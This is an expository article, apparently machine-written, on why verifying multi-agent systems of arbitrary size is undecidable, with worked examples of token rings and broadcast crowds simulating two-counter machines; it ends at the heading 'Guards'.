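# Undecidability in verifying multi-agent systems of arbitrary size and changing structure

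## What does it mean to verify a system of many agents?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification in every circumstance the specification covers, whereas testing examines only some of the system's possible behaviours. Computer scientists began by proving small programs correct by hand in the late 1960s, and engineers now routinely verify circuits and communication protocols by machine. Systems of many agents, such as vehicle fleets, robot swarms and server networks, are harder to verify because the agents act on their own and affect one another, and the designer often does not know how many there will be.

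A four-way stop shows why it is not enough to check agents one at a time. In North Carolina, when two vehicles reach an intersection at about the same time, the driver on the left must yield to the vehicle on the right, even where every road has a stop sign (Denning, *Who Has the Right of Way?*). If one vehicle arrives on each of the four roads at the same moment, each has another vehicle on its right, so all four drivers obey the rule by waiting and none of them ever moves. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) uses this deadlock to illustrate how a system can go wrong even if each agent is safe on its own.

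When four vehicles block one another at an intersection, human drivers can settle who goes first with a wave of the hand, but automated vehicles need a rule. If all four run the same deterministic program and face the same situation, they all make the same choice, so either all of them stay or all of them drive into the intersection together. Computer scientists call such agents anonymous because they run the same rules and cannot tell one another apart by name or position. Randomness breaks the symmetry. In the protocol presented in *A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022), vehicles that block one another at the stop line draw random numbers to settle who goes first. In the simulations of *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019), a blocked vehicle can accelerate with probability 0.25. A rule that favoured the northern road would also work, but only because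 the vehicles would then no longer be anonymous. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of a standoff on a real street between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab.

### Processes, configurations and properties

Analyzing the deadlock mathematically requires a model of the vehicle. The simplest is a finite-state process, a component with finitely many local states and fixed rules for moving between them. Aoki and Rajkumar give each vehicle six states, including approaching, waiting, crossing and yielding. Three states are enough for the four-way stop: away, waiting and crossing. A vehicle that is away may arrive at any time and start waiting. A waiting vehicle may start to cross if the intersection is empty and no vehicle is waiting on the road to its right. A crossing vehicle leaves and is then away again.

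Composition joins several processes into one system. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, gives a general model in which a graph records which processes can interact. At each step, either one process acts alone, or one process starts an action and some of its neighbours in the graph take part at the same time. The four-way stop is a composition of four copies of one process, arranged in a ring.

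A configuration is the state of the whole system at one moment. For the intersection, it is a list of four local states, such as (waiting, away, crossing, away). When agents can move, a configuration must also include their locations, so Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines it as the states of all components together with their positions on a map. A run is a sequence of configurations in which each follows from the previous one by a permitted step.

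Verification at this level concerns global properties, which are statements about the behaviour of the whole system. A safety property requires that the system never reach a bad configuration. An example is "No two vehicles are ever in the intersection together", which a finite run ending with two vehicles crossing is enough to refute. Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property, since a finite run leading to the configuration in which all four vehicles wait refutes it.

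A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, such as every waiting vehicle eventually crossing. While the system can still move, no finite part of a run can refute this property, because a waiting vehicle might cross later. Liveness can also fail without deadlock. If the vehicle on the right crosses, comes back and is waiting again before its neighbour has moved, and this repeats for ever, the neighbour never crosses even though traffic keeps moving.

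Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. In the formulas below, C₁ means "vehicle 1 is crossing", C₂ means "vehicle 2 is crossing", and W₁ means "vehicle 1 is waiting". G means "at all times", and F means "at some time from now on". The safety property for vehicles 1 and 2 is G ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), meaning that they are never both crossing at the same time. The liveness property for vehicle 1 is G (W₁ → F C₁), meaning that whenever it waits, it later crosses.

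### Checking a fixed number of agents

For four vehicles, a computer can settle both questions by exhaustive search, using a method called model checking. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, recounts that Clarke and Emerson proposed the method in the early 1980s and that Queille and Sifakis independently arrived at essentially the same one. Sifakis, who describes the method's limits with Harel, is therefore one of its founders.

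The program starts from the configuration in which all four vehicles are away. It lists every configuration that can be reached in one step, then does the same for each new configuration, skipping any it has already listed. Four vehicles with three local states each have 3⁴ = 81 configurations, so the list must stop growing. In the model above it stops at 48. The 33 missing configurations are exactly those with two or more vehicles crossing, which proves the safety property. Only one of the 48, the configuration with all four vehicles waiting, has no possible next step. The path to it, four arrivals in a row, is a counterexample to freedom from deadlock, and an engineer can use it to see what went wrong.

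Checking liveness takes a little more work because the relevant runs are infinite. An infinite run through finitely many configurations must visit at least one of them infinitely often, so the program looks for reachable loops in which a vehicle waits and never crosses, and for dead ends. This search also ends, so model checking a fixed number of finite-state processes always terminates in principle with a correct answer. For one widely used temporal logic, Clarke and colleagues give a running time proportional to the size of the configuration graph multiplied by the length of the formula.

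The graph can be enormous. A system of n processes with m local states each may have mⁿ configurations. With the six states of A-DRIVE, four vehicles have 1,296 combinations of local states and twenty have about 3.7 quadrillion. According to Clarke and colleagues, listing configurations one by one is adequate for about a million of them. Much of the field's later work went into compact representations that let a program handle huge sets of configurations at once. The growth in the number of configurations, called the state explosion problem, imposes a practical limit. Faster computers and better data structures raise that limit, and a finite amount of computation would be enough for any given number of agents.

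Even a completed search proves something only about a model. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, insists that the model be faithful to the real system, and considers this requirement a serious obstacle for systems that interact with people and physical surroundings. The next difficulty arises even when the model is perfect.

### Letting the number vary

Suppose n roads meet at the intersection instead of four, and each driver yields to the vehicle on the next road to the right. A model checker can check the system for n = 5, then n = 6, and so on, but each result covers only one size. A parameterised family is the infinite set of systems formed by composing 1, 2, 3 and more copies of the same process templates under one connection rule.

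Bloem and colleagues define the corresponding problem as follows. Take one or more process templates and a sequence of graphs G(1), G(2), G(3) and so on, for instance rings of growing size. Write S(n) for the system that results from placing copies of the templates on G(n), and let φ be a property. The parameterised model checking problem is to decide whether

for all n ∈ ℕ: S(n) ⊨ φ

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Everything difficult about the problem comes from the words "for all". Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, observes that in most models of this kind the system is finite once the number of processes is fixed, and that the trouble lies in having infinitely many such systems to deal with. Roupin approaches the matter from the opposite side and asks whether there is some number of processes for which a run brings one of them into a given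 state. If that state is an error, a yes means that the family is unsafe.

A person can analyse the n-road intersection without a computer. If every vehicle arrives before any of them crosses, each waits for the one on its right and the system is stuck, however many roads there are. The safety property also holds for every n, because a vehicle enters the intersection only when it is empty. An algorithm for the parameterised problem would have to give the correct answer for any templates, including those for which no argument covering every n is apparent.

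Checking many small sizes does not show that a system is correct at every size. Consider a car park whose gate counts the cars inside from 0 to 100 and then returns to 0, so the gate is a finite-state process with 101 local states. Checking every size up to 100 cars would find no fault, but with 101 cars in the system, the gate can show an empty car park when all of them are inside.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

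A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer on every input after finitely many steps. Model checking for a fixed number of finite-state processes is decidable. The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose that an algorithm H solved the halting problem. Then a program D could take the text of any program p and use H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if p would stop and stopping if p would run forever. When D receives its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, though the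 answer is obvious for many individual programs.

The halting problem is undecidable but still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. One can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. The opposite question, whether a program never stops, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could decide the halting problem by running both procedures side by side, since one of them would always eventually answer.

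The search for a faulty size is one-sided in the same way. We can check the system with one agent, then two, then three, and so on. Each check terminates, so if any size violates the property, the search eventually finds the smallest one that does. If every size is correct, the search runs forever, and the absence of a fault so far never proves that none exists. The existence of a violation is therefore semi-decidable. Deciding the parameterised problem would also require a procedure that confirms the correct families.

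Proofs that no such procedure exists usually start from a device much simpler than an ordinary computer. A two-counter machine, or Minsky machine, is a program with a finite list of instructions and two counters, each holding a whole number of any size from zero up. It can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter that is not zero, and test whether a counter is zero to choose its next instruction. To double the number in the first counter, it repeatedly subtracts one from that counter and adds two to the second until the first reaches zero.

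This is enough to simulate any computer program. A computer's memory can be represented as two stacks of binary digits, and each stack can be stored as a number. Adding a digit on top doubles the number and adds the digit, while removing a digit halves the number. Three counters can do this arithmetic, two for the stacks and one for scratch work. Two counters can replace these three, because one counter can store the values a, b and c together as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ. Adding one to a means multiplying this number by 2, and testing whether a is zero means testing whether the number is odd. The second counter is used for scratch work in the multiplication and division.

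A two-counter machine can run any program, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine ever halts. Roupin notes that whether a machine can reach a given instruction becomes decidable if the machine has only one counter or cannot test whether a counter is zero. Bloem and colleagues report that undecidability proofs for many-agent systems typically make the agents simulate a two-counter machine.

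### Five kinds of architecture

Besides having a variable number of agents, real systems differ in other ways from four fixed vehicles at a crossing. Sifakis and Harel distinguish five kinds of architecture, ordered by how much can change.

| Architecture | What can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing: a fixed number of components in fixed positions | A smart building with fixed microcontrollers |
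| Parametric | The number of components, known when the system starts | A token ring, in which processes in a circle pass on a token |
| Dynamic | Also which components exist, since new ones appear and old ones disappear during operation | A client-server system |
| Mobile | Also the positions of the components | A mobile telephone network |
| Self-organising | Also the rules of coordination, which depend on an agent's place in a structure | Self-driving cars that form a platoon, a close column behind a leader |

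The classification comes from earlier work by Sifakis, and the boundaries between its upper steps are not sharp. *Autonomous Systems* uses robot swarms as an example of a mobile architecture, while the 2023 article uses them as an example of a self-organising one. The lower steps are clearer. The four-way stop with one vehicle per road is static, and the version with n roads is parametric. A real junction, where different vehicles come and go, is at least dynamic.

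Sifakis and Harel hold that verification breaks down between the first two rows, static and parametric systems. Methods that succeed on static systems run into undecidability with parametric ones, even when every component is finite-state. From this they infer that formally verifying the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible. Five years earlier, Sifakis had called the verification of even very simple parametric systems intractable, but thought it worthwhile to look for practically relevant results, for example through semi-decision methods. However, *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) describes the problem as undecidable for certain network shapes and means of communication, and notes that research has concentrated on finding decidable cases. What does undecidability for parametric families imply for an autonomous system that someone intends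 to build?

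## Why can no algorithm verify finite-state agents in every number?

Apt and Kozen proved that no algorithm can verify every parameterised family in a three-page paper, *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986). In *Two three pages papers* (2012), Apt counted 275 citations of it. Researchers still cite it for the general result, most recently in *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2026).

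Apt and Kozen considered families of finite concurrent systems, with one system for each number n. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such family, whether a given temporal logic property holds for all n. According to Namjoshi's *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (1998), the essential idea is to have a ring of n processes simulate the first n steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A larger ring simulates more steps of the same computation, so a statement about all the rings amounts to a statement about the whole computation.

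*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) contains a short argument of the same kind. Take any program P for a two-counter machine and build a system S(n) that runs P for at most n steps, using a clock to count them. If P halts within n steps, S(n) enters a state called Halt. Otherwise, it enters a state called Loop. The property to verify is that S(n) never enters Halt.

We can check any single S(n) by running it for n steps. But S(n) violates the property exactly when P halts within n steps, so the property holds for every n exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that could verify every such family would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This kind of argument, called a reduction, translates a problem that no algorithm can solve into the problem at hand, showing that no algorithm can solve that one either.

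### What Π⁰₁-complete means

Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer (2019), in *On the Verification of Livelock-Freedom and Self-Stabilization on Parameterized Rings*, give the difficulty of Apt and Kozen's problem as Π⁰₁-complete. The label Π⁰₁ (read "pi-zero-one") comes from a classification of problems by the quantifiers needed to state them. Π stands for "for all", the 1 means there is a single block of such quantifiers, and the 0 means that they range over whole numbers. A problem belongs to Π⁰₁ if a yes answer means "for all n, R(n)", where an algorithm can check R(n) for each n. The parameterised model checking problem has this form because model checking can decide whether the property holds for each system size n. Its counterpart, Σ⁰₁, contains the problems in which a yes answer means "there is an n such that R(n)", such as the halting problem.

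"Complete" means that an algorithm can also translate every other problem in Π⁰₁ into this one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a computer can check each even number separately. A program can therefore go through these numbers and halt at the first one that is not such a sum. The family S(n) built from this program is safe at every size exactly if the conjecture is true. A general verification algorithm would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other Π⁰₁ statement.

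The family S(n) is a weak model of many agents because its clock must count to n, so larger systems need components with more states. A delivery robot does not gain memory when its owner buys more robots. Apt and Kozen's theorem has a similar gap, since it lets the individual programs change as n grows. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024) also point out in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* that the 1986 proof depends on agents with identities and on the structure of their communication. If undecidability arose only when the components grew, it would matter little to someone designing a fleet of identical machines.

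### Identical agents and a token

Suzuki's 1988 paper *Proving Properties of a Ring of Finite-State Machines* closed this gap. Each agent in Suzuki's ring is a finite-state process whose size does not depend on the number of agents, and it can pass messages only to the next agent in one direction. The only message is a single token that carries one of finitely many values, and the agent holding the token can change its value before passing it on. Real protocols use tokens to keep two agents from using a shared resource at once, by letting only the token's holder use it.

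Suzuki reduced the question of whether a Turing machine runs forever to verifying such rings, and the problem remains Π⁰₁-complete. Bloem and colleagues describe the agents as identical, but Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer object that one machine in the proof has a special role, because it alone accepts the symbol that starts the run.

Emerson and Namjoshi found a simpler proof in 1995. In their version, every agent clearly runs the same program, and the only difference between agents is that one holds the token at the start. They also replaced the Turing machine with a two-counter machine, which makes the construction short enough to follow in full.

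### How a ring simulates a two-counter machine

For any program P of a two-counter machine whose counters both start at zero, the ring that simulates it has one controller and n memory agents. The agent that holds the token at the start becomes the controller, and the others become memory agents.

Each memory agent stores two bits, one per counter, and all bits start at 0. A counter's value is the number of memory agents whose bit for that counter is 1. If three of five memory agents have a 1 for counter 1, then counter 1 has the value 3, no matter which three they are.

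The controller runs P's instructions one at a time. For each instruction that uses a counter, it puts a command on the token, sends the token round the ring and waits for it to come back. Seven token values are enough: "add", "subtract" and "test" for each of the two counters, and "done". Namjoshi also uses seven, divided slightly differently.

To add one to counter 1, the controller sends out the token "add to counter 1". A memory agent whose bit is already 1 passes the token on unchanged. The first memory agent whose bit is 0 sets it to 1 and changes the token to "done". The remaining agents only pass "done" along, so exactly one bit changes and the counter rises by one.

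Subtraction works the other way round. The first memory agent whose bit is 1 sets it to 0 and changes the token to "done".

To test whether counter 1 is zero, the controller sends out the token "test counter 1". Any memory agent whose bit is 1 changes the token to "done". If the token comes back unchanged, it has passed every memory agent without meeting a 1, so the counter is zero. If it comes back as "done", the counter is not zero. The controller then moves to the instruction that P prescribes for that result.

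The zero test is the most important of these operations, since a counter machine without one is much easier to analyse. The ring makes the test possible because one lap takes the token past every agent. No agent needs to store a number larger than one or any information about how many agents there are.

A ring with n memory agents cannot count beyond n. When every bit for a counter is 1 and the controller tries to add one more, the token returns still marked "add". The controller then enters a dead state, which has no outgoing transitions, so the simulation ends.

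Stopping is necessary because a ring that continued with a wrong count could wrongly indicate that P halts. Suppose P adds one to counter 1 twice, subtracts one, and then halts if the counter is zero and otherwise loops forever. P ends up with one in the counter and never halts. A ring with a single memory agent has room for only one of the two additions. If the controller ignored the failed addition, the subtraction would bring the counter to zero and the ring would halt, although P does not. With the dead state, a small ring may fail to finish a computation, but it never produces a result that P would not produce.

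### A worked example

The following program puts three into counter 1, moves the contents to counter 2 one unit at a time, and halts when counter 1 is empty.

1. Add one to counter 1.
2. Add one to counter 1.
3. Add one to counter 1.
4. If counter 1 is zero, go to line 7. Otherwise go to line 5.
5. Subtract one from counter 1.
6. Add one to counter 2 and go back to line 4.
7. Halt.

The error is the controller reaching line 7. One example is a ring of four agents, where the token passes from the controller to memory agents A, B and C in that order.

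The first "add" sets A's bit for counter 1. The second passes A, whose bit is already 1, and sets B's. The third passes A and B and sets C's. In the loop, the first test comes back as "done" because A has a 1, so the controller subtracts one from counter 1, which clears A's bit for that counter, and adds one to counter 2, which sets A's bit for that one. The next two rounds do the same with the bits of B and C. On the fourth test, the token passes three zeros and returns unchanged, so the controller halts.

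| Stage | Counter 1 (A, B, C) | Counter 2 (A, B, C) | Laps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Three units added | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| One unit moved | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Two units moved | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Three units moved | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| Last test finds zero, controller halts | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 13 |

A ring of three agents has only two memory agents. The first two additions succeed, but the third "add" returns unchanged because both bits are already set, so the controller enters the dead state after three laps. A ring of two agents stops at the second addition, and a controller on its own cannot store anything. The error requires three memory agents, so it first appears in a ring of four. It also appears in every larger ring, where the extra memory agents stay at zero.

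A model checker that tried the sizes in order would find no error with one, two or three agents. With four, it would return a counterexample in which the token changes hands 52 times. A memory agent has four possible pairs of bits, and while it holds the token it must also store one of seven values, so it has at most 4 + 4 × 7 = 32 local states. The controller for this program needs another 14: a sending state and a waiting state for each of the first six lines, plus the halt state and the dead state. The same template, with at most 46 local states, therefore works for a ring of any size.

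### From rings back to the halting problem

The construction works for every two-counter program P. The property to verify is G ¬halt, meaning that the controller never enters its halt state.

Suppose first that P halts after k steps. Each step adds at most one to a counter, so neither counter ever exceeds k. A ring with k memory agents therefore has enough room for its controller to follow P to the end, and this ring of k + 1 agents violates the property. Fewer memory agents can be enough, since the example takes 13 steps to reach its halt instruction but needs only three.

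Now suppose that P never halts. In a ring of any size, the controller carries out P's instructions correctly until an addition would exceed the memory, and then it stops in the dead state. If no addition exceeds the memory, it runs forever. In both cases it never enters the halt state, so the property holds for every size.

G ¬halt thus holds in rings of all sizes exactly when P does not halt. A short program could turn any given P into its agent template. If some algorithm solved the parameterised model checking problem, running it on that template would decide whether P halts. No such algorithm exists, because the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable.

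The property is a safety property that concerns a single local state of a single agent, which is about as simple as a property can be. Restricting engineers to simple specifications would therefore not make verification of these rings decidable.

The proof also needs fewer than seven token values. Namjoshi reduces the number to two by having agents send each value as a series of ones. To pass the value 3 to its neighbour, an agent sends the token marked 1 three times. Each time, the neighbour adds one to a small internal count and sends the token on marked 0, and the other agents relay it back to the sender. The sender then sends the token marked 0. Because the neighbour has started counting, it takes this as the end of the message and now holds both the token and the value 3. The transfer takes three laps and one further step, but the extra time does not affect undecidability.

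One bit on the token is therefore enough for undecidability, whereas rings whose token carries no value have small cutoffs for many properties. Undecidability also requires that the agents can change the bit any number of times. Emerson and Kahlon showed in 2004 that, for a logic that cannot refer to the exact next step, the problem is decidable if the token's value can change only a bounded number of times.

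### Violations can be confirmed, safety cannot

Violations are semi-decidable, because a search through growing sizes eventually finds any that exist. The ring construction shows that safety at every size is not semi-decidable. If a procedure could confirm every safe family, running it alongside that search would decide whether P halts.

The half that remains possible can work very well. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer built a tool called Prop that looks for livelocks, which are infinite runs that never reach the states the designer wants. One of their tests was a colouring protocol on a one-way ring, where an agent changes its colour if it matches that of the agent before it. The aim is for all neighbours to end up with different colours. Prop found livelocks in less than 11 microseconds on average, and with M colours they occurred in rings of M² agents. Prop looks for repeating patterns in the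 agents' actions and then works out which ring sizes they fit, rather than searching through configurations.

No improvement to such a tool can make it confirm every correct design as well.

### No computable cutoff covers all designs

A cutoff would make an endless search unnecessary. It is a number c such that a property holds for every size if it holds for all sizes up to c. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) explain in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* that if one cutoff covers a whole class of designs and properties, an algorithm can decide the problem by model checking the finitely many systems up to that size. The problem is undecidable for rings whose token carries a bit, so no single cutoff covers them all.

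No computable formula can give a different cutoff for each design either, even one that depends on how many local states an agent has. If such a formula existed, an algorithm could calculate the cutoff, check all sizes up to it, and thereby decide the halting problem.

The smallest faulty size can be very large even for a small template. For example, a program can put one into counter 1 and then double the number 20 times, moving it back and forth between the counters. Each doubling takes four lines, which test the first counter, subtract one from it, and add one to the second counter twice. With the initial addition and the final halt, the program has 82 lines. It needs room for 2²⁰ units, so the error first appears with 1,048,577 agents, and checking every size up to a million would find no fault. Ten more doublings, or 40 more lines, raise the smallest faulty size above a billion.

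In this case a person can find the answer by reading the program, but there is no general way to calculate in advance how much memory a program will use. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) notes that even for a two-counter machine, it is undecidable whether the counters stay bounded.

For any one design and property, a cutoff exists. If the design fails at some size, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, 1 is a cutoff. But one must already know whether the design is safe to know which number is right.

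Aminof and colleagues give a subtler example, in which agents pass a plain token around networks other than rings. For each number k, a cutoff covers all properties that refer to k agents in a logic without a "next step" operator. But for certain families of networks, no algorithm can decide these properties for every k, and none can compute the cutoff from k.

### Rings in which every agent starts alike

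Emerson and Namjoshi's agents all run the same program, but the token marks one of them as the controller. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer's one-way rings have no token and no special agent. Any configuration can be the initial one, because they were studying self-stabilising systems, which must recover from any state that a fault may put them in. Each agent has a fixed number of possible values, reads the value of the agent before it, and follows a deterministic rule. After acting, it cannot act again until the agent before it has changed.

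They proved that deciding whether such rings are free of livelocks at every size is still Π⁰₁-complete. They used a tiling problem rather than simulating a counter machine, because a ring that starts in an arbitrary configuration has no agreed controller or empty memory. The problem is to decide whether a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane in a repeating pattern so that touching edges always match.

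An agent's action resembles a tile. It takes in two values, the previous agent's and the agent's own, and produces a new value for the agent. The next agent along the ring reads this new value, and so does the agent itself the next time it acts. One can therefore lay out a run as a grid, with positions in the ring from left to right and successive actions from top to bottom. A pattern that repeats in both directions corresponds to a livelock in a ring of some size.

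The result holds whether agents act one at a time or all at once, even if the scheduler must eventually take every step that is possible infinitely often. It does not extend to every property, since freedom from deadlock is decidable for parameterised rings. The proof concerns livelocks, and hence liveness, so it complements the token-ring proof, which shows that safety is undecidable when one agent starts with the token.

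### A token without values

With a plain token on a one-way ring, an agent can do little more than hold the token or pass it on. Aminof and colleagues showed that verification becomes undecidable again on a two-way ring if the agent holding the token can choose which way to send it and a waiting agent can refuse it from one side. The token still carries no value, so the only information it conveys is the direction it arrives from.

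As before, the agent that starts with the token becomes the controller, and every other agent becomes a memory agent that stores one bit for each counter. The six commands (add, subtract and test, for each of two counters) are numbered 0 to 5. Each memory agent also stores a command number, which starts at 0.

The controller selects a command by sending the token clockwise. Each memory agent adds one to its command number, going from 5 back to 0, and passes the token on clockwise until the token returns to the controller. For example, to select command 2, which tests counter 1, when the stored number is 0, the controller sends the token round clockwise twice.

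To execute the command, the controller sends the token counterclockwise. If the command is to add one to counter 1, each memory agent whose bit is already 1 records that a command is in progress and passes the token on. The first agent whose bit is 0 sets it to 1 and sends the token back clockwise. Each agent on the way back has a record of the command in progress, so it clears the record and passes the token on without raising its command number. The controller gets the token back on the same side it sent it from, which indicates success.

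If no agent has room, the token keeps going counterclockwise and reaches the controller from the other side. In the worked example, this happens on the third addition in a ring of three agents. The controller then sends the token clockwise forever instead of entering a dead state. It issues no more commands, so the simulation ends even though the ring keeps moving.

The zero test uses the same signal. A memory agent whose bit is 0 passes the token on counterclockwise, and one whose bit is 1 sends it back. If the token goes all the way round, the counter is zero, and the controller sends it once clockwise so that every agent can clear its record. The ring can therefore add, subtract and test for zero without putting any value on the token. A ring of n agents can still count to n − 1. The controller reaches its halt state in some ring exactly when P halts.

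Aminof and colleagues also considered agents that can choose where to send the token but cannot tell where it came from. For these they used a more elaborate network, with 2n memory agents and nine special agents. One special agent is the controller, and the other eight stand for the outcomes "zero", "not zero", "incremented" and "decremented" for each of the two counters. A memory agent that receives the token cannot tell which command the controller intended, so it guesses one, carries it out, and sends the token to the agent for the corresponding outcome. The property under verification refers to all nine special agents and excludes every run in which the token reaches the controller from the wrong outcome agent. The remaining runs simulate the two-counter machine correctly, so the problem is undecidable for these agents too.

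## Which ways of communicating make verification undecidable?

In the token rings, the controller can test a counter for zero because the token passes every agent in one lap. Drones on a shared radio channel have no such lap. Any drone can interact with any other, so an agent's position carries no information. Whether such agents can still simulate a two-counter machine depends on how they communicate, and sometimes on the property being verified.

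### Identities and structure

Guillou and colleagues observed that Apt and Kozen's proof uses agents with identities and a fixed communication structure. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) explains how closely identities and communication structure are connected. Each agent in a line has a number i between 1 and N, and its program contains instructions such as "if i < N, send the value to agent i + 1". The agents can then serve as the cells of a Turing machine's tape. Each stores a symbol and whether the machine's head is over its cell, and the agent under the head also stores the machine's current state.

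Verification remains undecidable even when every agent can reach every other, as long as the agents keep their identifying numbers, because the numbers are enough to recreate the line. Ayikudi Ramachandrakumar's *Computational Complexity of Verifying Parameterized Systems* (2024) reports that almost all verification problems are undecidable for agents with identities. Verification can also be undecidable without identities if the structure remains. Emerson and Namjoshi's ring agents have no numbers, but they can simulate any program using a token that carries a single bit.

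Esparza calls agents without identities or structure an anonymous crowd. A configuration of a crowd is just a count of the agents in each local state. One of Esparza's examples is a network of cars that warn one another of traffic jams, where identities would be harmful because someone could use them to track individual cars.

A crowd can still store numbers as the rings do, by spreading each counter over the memory agents. Each memory agent is in one of the local states Idle, One and Two. The number of agents in One is the value of counter 1, and the number in Two is the value of counter 2. The crowd also needs a controller that can move exactly one agent between Idle and One and confirm that no agent is in One. Esparza compares four common ways of communicating by who receives a message and by whether agents that all start in the same state can produce a single leader.

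| Mechanism | Who receives a message | Can identical agents produce a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Every other agent | Yes |
| Shared variable with a lock | At least one agent | Yes |
| Pairwise meeting (rendezvous) | One agent, and the sender waits until there is one | No |
| Shared variable without a lock | Possibly nobody | No |

With broadcast, the first agent to send a message becomes the leader, and every agent that receives it becomes a follower. With a lock, the first agent to obtain it becomes the leader. Pairwise meetings cannot produce a leader, because whenever one agent makes a move, any number of others can make the same move right after it.

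A leader alone does not provide a zero test. If the controller requests a response from the agents in One and gets none, One may be empty or may contain an agent that has not acted yet. The controller cannot distinguish these cases using meetings or a locked variable. Even with broadcast, it is decidable whether some agent can reach a given unsafe state, and Esparza concludes that a crowd needs identities to have the full power of a Turing machine. That conclusion covers only safety under these four mechanisms.

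### Broadcast and wrong guesses

Esparza, Finkel and Mayr (1999) proved in *On the Verification of Broadcast Protocols* that liveness is undecidable for agents that communicate by broadcast. In the proof idea that Bloem and colleagues outline, the controller guesses whether a counter is zero by choosing freely between two branches, so it can guess wrong. The proof must make wrong guesses harmless, which it can do with an argument from Mayr's *Lossy Counter Machines* (1998).

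To add one to counter 1, the controller broadcasts a request, and any idle agent may reply. The reply is also a broadcast. The agent that sends it moves to One, the other idle agents withdraw when they receive it, and the controller goes on to the next instruction. If no agent is idle, no reply comes and the simulation stops. Subtraction works the same way with the agents in One.

At a zero test, the controller guesses which branch to take. If it guesses "not zero", it requests a subtraction followed by an addition, and it gets stuck if the guess is wrong. If it guesses "zero", it broadcasts this guess, and every agent in One moves to a state called Lost, which it can never leave. This broadcast permanently removes at least one agent from the memory if the guess is wrong, and has no effect if it is right.

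When the simulated program P halts, the controller broadcasts a restart message. All agents in One and Two return to Idle, and the controller runs P again from the beginning.

If P halts, a large enough crowd can simulate it correctly again and again, so some run reaches the halt state infinitely often. Conversely, suppose some run reaches the halt state infinitely often. The crowd is finite and lost agents never return, so the run contains only finitely many wrong guesses. After the last wrong guess, the controller still completes a simulation from restart to halt, and this simulation is correct, so P halts. An algorithm that could decide whether such a run exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

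A program that adds one to counter 1, then halts if the counter is zero and otherwise loops forever, never halts. But in a crowd with five memory agents, the controller can add one, wrongly guess that the counter is zero, and halt. Each false halt uses up one agent, so after five of them no idle agent is left and the next addition gets no reply. A larger crowd can allow more false halts, but only finitely many.

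Safety is different because a single false halt would violate it. The controller in this example can reach its halt state after two instructions even though the program never halts, so the construction does not show that safety is undecidable.

Esparza and colleagues state that even the simpler question of whether a broadcast protocol can run forever at all is undecidable. Mayr's construction adds a counter that goes up after every instruction and returns to zero only at a restart. A crowd simulating this counter uses up one more idle agent with each instruction, so it can keep running only if the controller keeps reaching the halt state. Some crowd therefore has an infinite run exactly if P halts.

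### Properties that test for zero

The same crowd also works for a question about finite runs if the controller, when P halts, broadcasts a message that sends every agent except the lost ones to a state called Final. All agents can then be in Final together only if no guess was wrong, and hence only if P halts. Asking whether all agents can be in Final together is called the synchronisation problem, and Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder proved it undecidable for broadcast in *Wait-Only Broadcast Protocols Are Easier to Verify* (2025). Whether at least one agent can reach Final remains decidable. Synchronisation is harder because it also requires that no agent be in Lost, which amounts to a zero test.

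Guillou and colleagues also showed that synchronisation and the recurrence of a transition become decidable if no local state allows an agent both to send and to receive. The additions described above need a state that allows both, because an agent that may reply must also be able to receive another agent's reply.

Forbidding states that allow both sending and receiving does not make verification decidable for every mechanism. In a non-blocking rendezvous, at most one agent receives a message, and the sender proceeds even if there is no receiver. Java's `notify` command works this way. Because a message reaches only one agent, it can change a counter by one without other agents having to withdraw. A controller can also send "counter 1 is zero" and continue whether or not an agent receives it. If the guess is wrong, one agent moves from One to Lost. According to *Safety Analysis of Parameterised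 Networks with Non-Blocking Rendez-Vous* (2023), synchronisation is undecidable here even under the restriction.

Verification can be undecidable even if agents do not communicate, provided the property is expressive enough. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) proves this for a model of fault-tolerant algorithms in which agents check only their own status. In the proof, one agent simulates the control of a program with counters, and each of the others stores at most one unit of one counter. The agents cannot coordinate their steps, so the property has to apply only to runs in which the steps match.

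### Guards

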